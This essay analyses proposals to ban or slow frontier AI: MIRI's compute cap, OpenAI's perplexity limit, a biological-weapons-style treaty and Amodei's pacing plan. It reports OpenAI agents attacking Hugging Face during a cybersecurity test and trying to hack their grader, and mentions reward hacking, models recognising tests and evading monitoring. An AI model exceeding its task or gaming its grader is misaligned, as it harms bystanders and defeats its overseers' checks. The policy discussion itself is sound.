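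Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. Running at 40% of full speed, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could therefore do modest work unobserved, but it would need years to train a forbidden model.

MIRI's researchers write that nobody knows at what scale of training the danger begins, so they chose a low threshold to be safe. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models, but the threshold would bar anyone from training another on that scale.

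A cap this low would also catch scientific models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and can write new genetic sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each piece of data, which gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

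This is more than twice MIRI's limit. The draft encourages exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars, but someone would have to decide whether a model that writes DNA sequences is safe.

MIRI's plan would also restrict research into better training methods, where a single idea can greatly reduce the computation needed. By one estimate, the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. The draft calls restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argues that if only computation were limited, better algorithms would keep raising capabilities. The restriction would stop some academics from working on more efficient training, even if they only wanted to save electricity.

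A high threshold that restricts only the largest training runs, by contrast, may miss some of the most capable models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that, and many took far fewer.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for banning a weapon before armies have used it widely. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and a soldier who accidentally blinds someone while using one lawfully does not break the rule. Armies gave up little because the protocol defines the weapon by its purpose. MIRI's cap is more like a ban on every laser above a certain power. Inspectors could enforce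 such a ban by measuring power, but it would also take away the lasers that factories use to cut steel.

The draft also assumes that development will stop before any model can do much of the work of AI research, which may soon be out of date. It would therefore let people keep using existing models. Its authors warned that if a model could already do that work, governments would have to control how people used it, which would mean much more intrusive inspections. Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest that a treaty signed in 2027 might need those controls from the start.

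### Capping a measured level

A developer can get round a cap on computation by finding a more efficient way to train. OpenAI's leaders therefore want to limit the capabilities of the trained system. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

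Their preferred yardstick, alongside other tests, is perplexity. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, a developer shows the model text that it has not trained on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

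Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Its log-perplexity is about 0.92, so its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5. This means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's log-perplexity figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* a week before Altman and Brockman's proposal. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw transformative abilities emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

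The proposal would bind only the companies that agreed to it, and nobody yet knows what would count as a breach. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that it does not specify what milestone developers must reach before passing the first limit, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints.

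Kaplan replied on 4 December with evidence that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity measures pretraining, but companies then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it succeeds at tasks. This can make the model far more capable without changing its pretraining score. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which a higher score is better.

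| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that prohibited models with a perplexity score below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

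Kaplan also thinks developers could easily manipulate the measure. Under a cap they would want a worse score, and might get one by leaving some kinds of text out of pretraining and teaching the model about them later. Companies also use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Other companies could run the same test only if OpenAI gave them the sample, and then they could train on it.

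A cap might make models less safe. Kaplan warns that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining misbehaved less, and misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan adds that these scores are harder to interpret because models have become better at recognising tests.

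His figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI did not propose that. Kaplan prefers to test finished models, including for the ability to evade monitoring, and to have outside auditors work inside the companies. Both companies therefore favor using several measures but disagree about how much weight to give perplexity.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how smart a model is relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. Judged by perplexity, AI passed human ability years ago, when it was still bad at most jobs.

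Such a cap would restrict almost no one outside the leading laboratories. Inside them, it would stop all work that needed a better-pretrained model, including medical research, until the developers met the milestone.

### Would the biological weapons rule work for AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention avoids both technical thresholds and lists of dangerous traits by asking what a germ is for. A similar rule for AI might read:

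> Each State Party undertakes never in any circumstances to train, acquire or retain AI models of types and with capabilities that have no justification for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes.

A ban based on a model's purpose would work well against a model that a government trained to design pathogens. If a defence ministry trained a model to make plague resist every antibiotic and gave the results to missile engineers, the model would be illegal no matter how little computation it took to train. Inspectors could infer its purpose from its training data, the tests its makers ran and the people who used it. A public health agency could still keep a model that recognised dangerous sequences in orders for synthetic DNA.

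The rule would also permit useful models that a cap on computation would prohibit. Scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford have used AI to design viruses that kill bacteria, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, which is good evidence of a peaceful purpose.

But a model's purpose can change quickly. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug company described an experiment in which they took drug-design software that normally penalised toxic molecules and made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The rule would prohibit keeping the altered software as a weapons tool but allow the original, which anyone with the same skills could alter in the same way.

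The rule works worst for a general model that can design pathogens but wasn't built to. Its developer can justify almost any knowledge of biology by pointing to medicine. The treaty's limit on quantities helps with germs, but it has no equivalent for models, because a single copy can serve both a hospital and a terrorist, and anyone with the file can make more copies.

Regulators would need some other sign that a developer was keeping more of a dangerous capability than it could justify. They could ask who has access to the model and whether its safeguards reliably block dangerous requests. A developer might have to remove detailed knowledge of viruses from the version it sold to the public, for example, and offer the full version only to vetted biologists.

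None of this would stop a company from building a superintelligence for peaceful purposes and losing control of it. The treaty's drafters could also ban any model that its developer can't show to be under reliable human control. But inspectors would then have to judge whether a model was safe, whatever its purpose, which is closer to licensing medicines than to banning weapons.

### What would a prohibition gain and cost?

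The best reason to ban something outright, instead of fining people who misuse it, is that nobody could repair the harm. Browne notes that scientists went ahead with the first atomic test after calculating that it was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. He writes that leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance and say no technical means of controlling AI smarter than people is in sight. MIRI's researchers add that governments can't safely put off a pause, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely will find this less persuasive and may prefer to correct problems as they arise.

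A ban is also supposed to draw a clear line, and the proposals for AI show how hard that is. Inspectors can count computing operations, but these are only loosely related to danger, and there is no agreed test for superintelligence, which is what people fear. Governments can reduce the problem by setting a measurable limit well below the level they think dangerous, as MIRI proposes, but they would then prohibit a good deal of harmless work.

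Supporters also hope that a ban would create a stigma that discourages talented people from working on superintelligence. A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind have already publicly supported the Sanders bill while employed at those companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But stigma did not prevent the Soviet Union from recruiting thousands of scientists to work on germ weapons, and it would probably be weaker for a product that people use every day.

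The greatest harm from a ban may be the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, each year of delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75% risk of human extinction, counting only people alive today. MIRI's proposed halt might last for decades, and a 20-year ban would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 15 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who put the total risk at 10% would therefore reject such a ban.

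But that assumption is extreme. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, the ban would need to reduce the risk by just 1.5 points. If the ban allowed narrower AI tools, they could save some of the same people in the meantime. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which many people think matters enormously. The calculation is still a good reason to set conditions for lifting a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence does this, but the Sanders bill doesn't. MIRI suggests requiring years of demonstrated success at solving alignment problems, along with strong controls on misuse.

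A ban would also give officials a lot of power. A column in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that AI poses serious dangers but warns that a federal department with authority over every advanced system could become politicised. MIRI's researchers admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Both dangers are real, and lawmakers can reduce the risk of government abuse by writing narrower rules. An official who enforces a fixed numerical limit has less room to favour friends than one who decides which traits "could lead to" superintelligence.

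Finally, a ban could help whoever breaks it. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might reach the current US level in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the coalition to restrict exports of chips, impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden projects.

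How much a violator would gain depends on what the ban covers. Ignoring Europe's rule against using AI to read employees' emotions would give a country almost no advantage over Europe, but secretly breaking a cap on training compute could soon give it the most capable AI in the world. The lower the cap, the smaller the data centre it would need to hide.

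## Will developers and governments stop if their rivals do?

A company that builds frontier AI only because its rivals do would have no reason to continue if they stopped. It should be willing to make a conditional commitment, a promise to stop or slow down if rivals verifiably do the same. It should also work to get rivals to agree to this, since by its own account it would rather nobody built frontier AI. Outsiders can check whether a company does these two things, so they are a fair test of anyone who makes the inevitability argument.

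Two leading developers had made promises of this kind, or come close, before the autumn of 2026. In January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of its research it was delegating to its own models. According to Fortune (2026), the company supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions.

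Such conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a company promises to stop if all five of its main rivals do, and each rival has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. The odds improve if one company's agreement makes others more likely to agree, which is a good reason to make the promise in public. But a company that expects at least one rival to refuse can promise a great deal without expecting to have to stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software engineer who distrusts Anthropic, calls the company's June promise "a pledge that never has to be kept". A company's efforts to get its condition met are more informative than the promise itself.

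### What changed Amodei's mind

In January Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his alarm at what OpenAI's agents had done to the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network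 of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

Amodei also explained why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. Models then could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn what can go wrong by studying today's models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

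This argument does not depend on what rivals do, since someone who believed it in 2023 would have had little enthusiasm for a pause even if every other company had agreed to one. It also assumes that alignment research is the only good use of a pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter by employees of AI companies, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress across the whole frontier. Governments and engineers could have started developing those tools in 2023, when the models were weak.

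### The three steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, not that they should halt training. He also wants outsiders to confirm that companies have done this.

Amodei's first step is to put independent evaluators inside each company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would check how the company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. It is the most important step for a conditional commitment, because a company can't respond to a rival's restraint unless somebody reliable reports it.

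The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The third is for those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei described four levels of agreement, from most to least feasible. The last column covers how one country could check another.

| What governments would agree | Amodei's view | How a rival could check |
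|---|---|---|
| To ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Most feasible | With difficulty, since a government could break the ban in secret |
| To test models for cyber and biological dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Harder | By repeating the tests on released models |
| To set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Harder still | Only with access to the companies' internal work |
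| To limit the overall rate of development substantially, or pause it | Hardest, and unlikely | By tracking chips and watching large data centres |

Amodei's order reflects how much each government would have to give up, not how easily others could catch it cheating. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side able to deter the other. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the policy analyst Aditya Sinha points out that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Sinha's preferred precedent is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. A pause on large training runs might be easier to verify than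 a speed limit, even though governments would find it harder to accept.

### What he kept of the race

Amodei argued that democracies should not slow down by themselves by more than their lead over China. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that if they do, projects associated with the Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports. To achieve this, he proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. In January, he had already wanted to use chip controls to gain time. In September, he also demanded that American companies use some of their existing lead to slow down.

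His ceiling implies a small budget. Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *p* of their present speed, while Chinese developers continue at a fraction *c* of theirs, and that both now advance equally fast. China catches up after

*T* = *L*/(*c* − *p*) months

and by then the Americans have gained *T*(1 − *p*) months compared with going at full speed. If China does not slow at all, *c* is 1, and the gain is exactly *L* however hard the Americans brake. With a lead of seven months, they gain seven months. Amodei hopes for a year or two, so he needs either a much larger lead or a slower China.

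If American developers slowed down, China might slow too, even without an agreement, because its developers would have less to copy. If the Americans went at half speed and the Chinese at three-quarters, China would take 28 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain 14 months. If both went at half speed, China would never catch up. These speeds are illustrative. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. It also concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China.

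Sinha objects that asking America to slow down while widening its lead will not persuade China to stop. He applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is far behind has more reason to race, and stops only if it comes to see a catastrophe as bad enough. By that reasoning, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more than withholding chips. The model does not represent time, so it leaves out the extra time that chip controls provide. But if the aim is a joint pause, the controls make diplomacy harder, and Amodei says much less about how to overcome that. Anthropic has argued that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety once it has secured its advantage in compute.

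### Three endorsements

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay within two days. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the same thing for weeks and would also admit independent evaluators. He said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He thought details still needed work and linked the plan to DeepMind's own call for an industry-wide standards body.

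Sinha notes that none of the three named a rate of progress, and says that their endorsements therefore required no sacrifice. That is a little unfair to Altman, because after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI had paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* adds that the company's largest planned training run reportedly remained on hold while it put new safeguards in place. OpenAI did this without a promise from Anthropic or China.

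Musk's record is less encouraging. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI called Trump in August to stop a plan for the industry to regulate itself, because they thought it would entrench the three leading laboratories. Musk may have had good reasons to dislike that plan, but someone who says he races only because others do should be suggesting a better one.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

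On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down further on its own. It had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and prevent the theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

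Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would still let its researchers use the newest model for about 11 of every 13 weeks, while a 90-day wait would keep them permanently one generation behind.

Tech Trenches makes two good objections to the training delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one. The company had also already told investors in October that it would delay the run by more than a month, and it listed the cost of such safety measures among the risks to its business. Tech Trenches believes the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Embedded evaluators could answer the first objection if they had enough access, but they may not have it yet. In *On Dario's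 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the companies have stopped short of fully employee-like access to protect their intellectual property.

The November essay also shows that the inevitability argument explains only part of what Anthropic does. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals, so if China and every American competitor stopped, Anthropic would still have the other two reasons to continue.

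thezvi therefore wants Amodei to answer a question that the blogger Scott Alexander had put to him, which is whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If the answer is yes, Amodei should say so and treat the problem as one of getting everyone to agree. If it is no, he should stop relying on China to explain why Anthropic continues. In June his company had laid down terms for supporting a pause, and in November he called a pause undesirable without saying whether those terms would change his mind.

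### Policies that depend on rivals

Some companies account for their rivals' behaviour in their safety policies, though usually as a reason to take less care. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed and to announce the adjustment publicly before making it. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

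This clause makes premise 2 of the inevitability argument a company rule, and its merit depends on the kind of danger. If a rival has already released a model that teaches people to make nerve gas, a second may add little danger, since people can already get the recipe from the first. The same reasoning fails for systems that could escape their makers' control, because each one adds a separate chance of disaster. OpenAI's framework covers self-improving AI as well as biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and the clause is hard to defend for self-improving AI. It is also hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that competitive pressure can't justify recklessness, unless OpenAI applies the clause's conditions very strictly.

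In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In 2024 it added an exception much like OpenAI's. If a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

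In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its general promise to stop even if its rivals did not. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it both leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

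Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway, so the weaker policy did not rule out restraint. Nobody can know whether the stronger policy would have produced more. But in 2025 an outsider could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it trained a model that its safeguards could not handle. Now the outsider would first have to show that Anthropic was in the lead and that its leaders thought the danger significant.

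Both companies could also have committed to do more if their rivals did. For example, a policy could require stronger safeguards, or a longer wait before each training run, once two named competitors had adopted the same rule and evaluators had confirmed it. This condition would have a fair chance of being met because it would involve few companies and set out exactly what each had to do.

### Washington and Beijing

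The two governments have offered much less than the companies. Trump dismissed calls to slow down, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. He called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman replied indirectly to Trump, saying Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

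Trump did not say that he would slow down if China did. He wants to win, which is different from believing that nobody can stop, so a Chinese offer to stop might not satisfy him. Technology companies helped spread this attitude in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Executives who now want a slowdown have to persuade an administration that heard the opposite from their industry for years.

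An editorial in Beijing's state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, the editorial accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from the global governance of AI. The *Global Times* is a nationalist tabloid, so its editorial was not a diplomatic reply. But Amodei does openly want to keep the lead over China as large as possible, and Chinese officials could easily see that. The editorial also said that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so the newspaper at least accepted that such a risk exists.

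Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI safety incidents and encouraged further cooperation on AI safety. A hotline doesn't restrict AI development, but it could help each government learn of accidents that would otherwise look like attacks, and it could spread the kind of evidence that changed Amodei's mind. In a hopeful precedent, Washington and Moscow agreed on their first hotline in June 1963 and signed the ban on most nuclear tests that August. But they had already been negotiating over tests for about five years, while the United States and China have hardly begun to discuss limits on AI.

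On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but if they were already working inside the companies, they could check whether those companies kept to any limit they later adopted.

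### Cartels, cheats and critics

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, so a pact to develop better models more slowly could look like a cartel. Even a public promise to stop if competitors stop might look like an invitation to form one. Amodei has asked the government for waivers. Altman says OpenAI can begin without them, and he is right about anything a company does alone. The law mainly obstructs the joint limits in Amodei's second step.

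Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes a waiver because it would let a few powerful laboratories in one country decide how fast everyone may go. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow. An agreement reached now could lock in the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. This is a good reason to let a public body set the limits, but a weaker reason to have no limits, since the leader's interest in a slowdown does not make the danger less real.

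Others think any pacing of AI development would benefit China. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* describes the July letter as "unilateral technological disarmament", although its signatories had asked for an international effort. The writer expects a joint agreement to bind only one side, and cites the Paris climate accord, under which the United States pledged early cuts while China let its emissions rise until about 2030. He also thinks nobody could inspect Chinese AI. Outsiders can find large data centres, but he is right that they can't tell from satellite pictures whether a company is obeying a limit on how fast it develops AI. Until China admits inspectors, an American government could prudently agree to limits on chips and large training runs, but not to a limit on recursive self-improvement that it couldn't check.

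Greg Casar thinks pacing AI development is not enough. He responded to Amodei's November essay by repeating that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, delaying it by a year would save people only if they used the year to work out how to control it or to agree on a ban.

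### Stopping first, for a while

Campaigners who want AI companies to stop disagree about whether a company should stop before its rivals do. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but argued in November against telling individual companies and employees to stop regardless of what others do. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a global pause probably won't happen and that, without one, people will be safer if developers who care about alignment stay at the frontier. thezvi disagrees and thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on.

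In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a third course that avoids much of this dispute. A leading company would stop its frontier training, or all its capabilities research, and resume if the others did not follow. It would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams and adjust the definition later with other companies and governments.

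Irving also disputes the common belief that companies will accept a conditional promise more easily than a unilateral pause. To keep a conditional promise, executives have to judge whether rivals have really stopped, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about one another's strategy, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. An executive who has already stopped has the simpler task of checking, on a fixed date, whether anyone else has stopped too.

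A company that stopped for three months as a trial might lose its place to a domestic competitor, whatever happened in China, because the leading American laboratories are so closely matched. But the loss would be limited, and the company would learn whether its rivals had been waiting for someone else to move. Anthropic's six-week delay could have been such a trial. Amodei encouraged other companies to take similar steps, but OpenAI and Google cannot prolong the delay by joining it, because Anthropic will restart in January if it is satisfied with its own security and alignment work.
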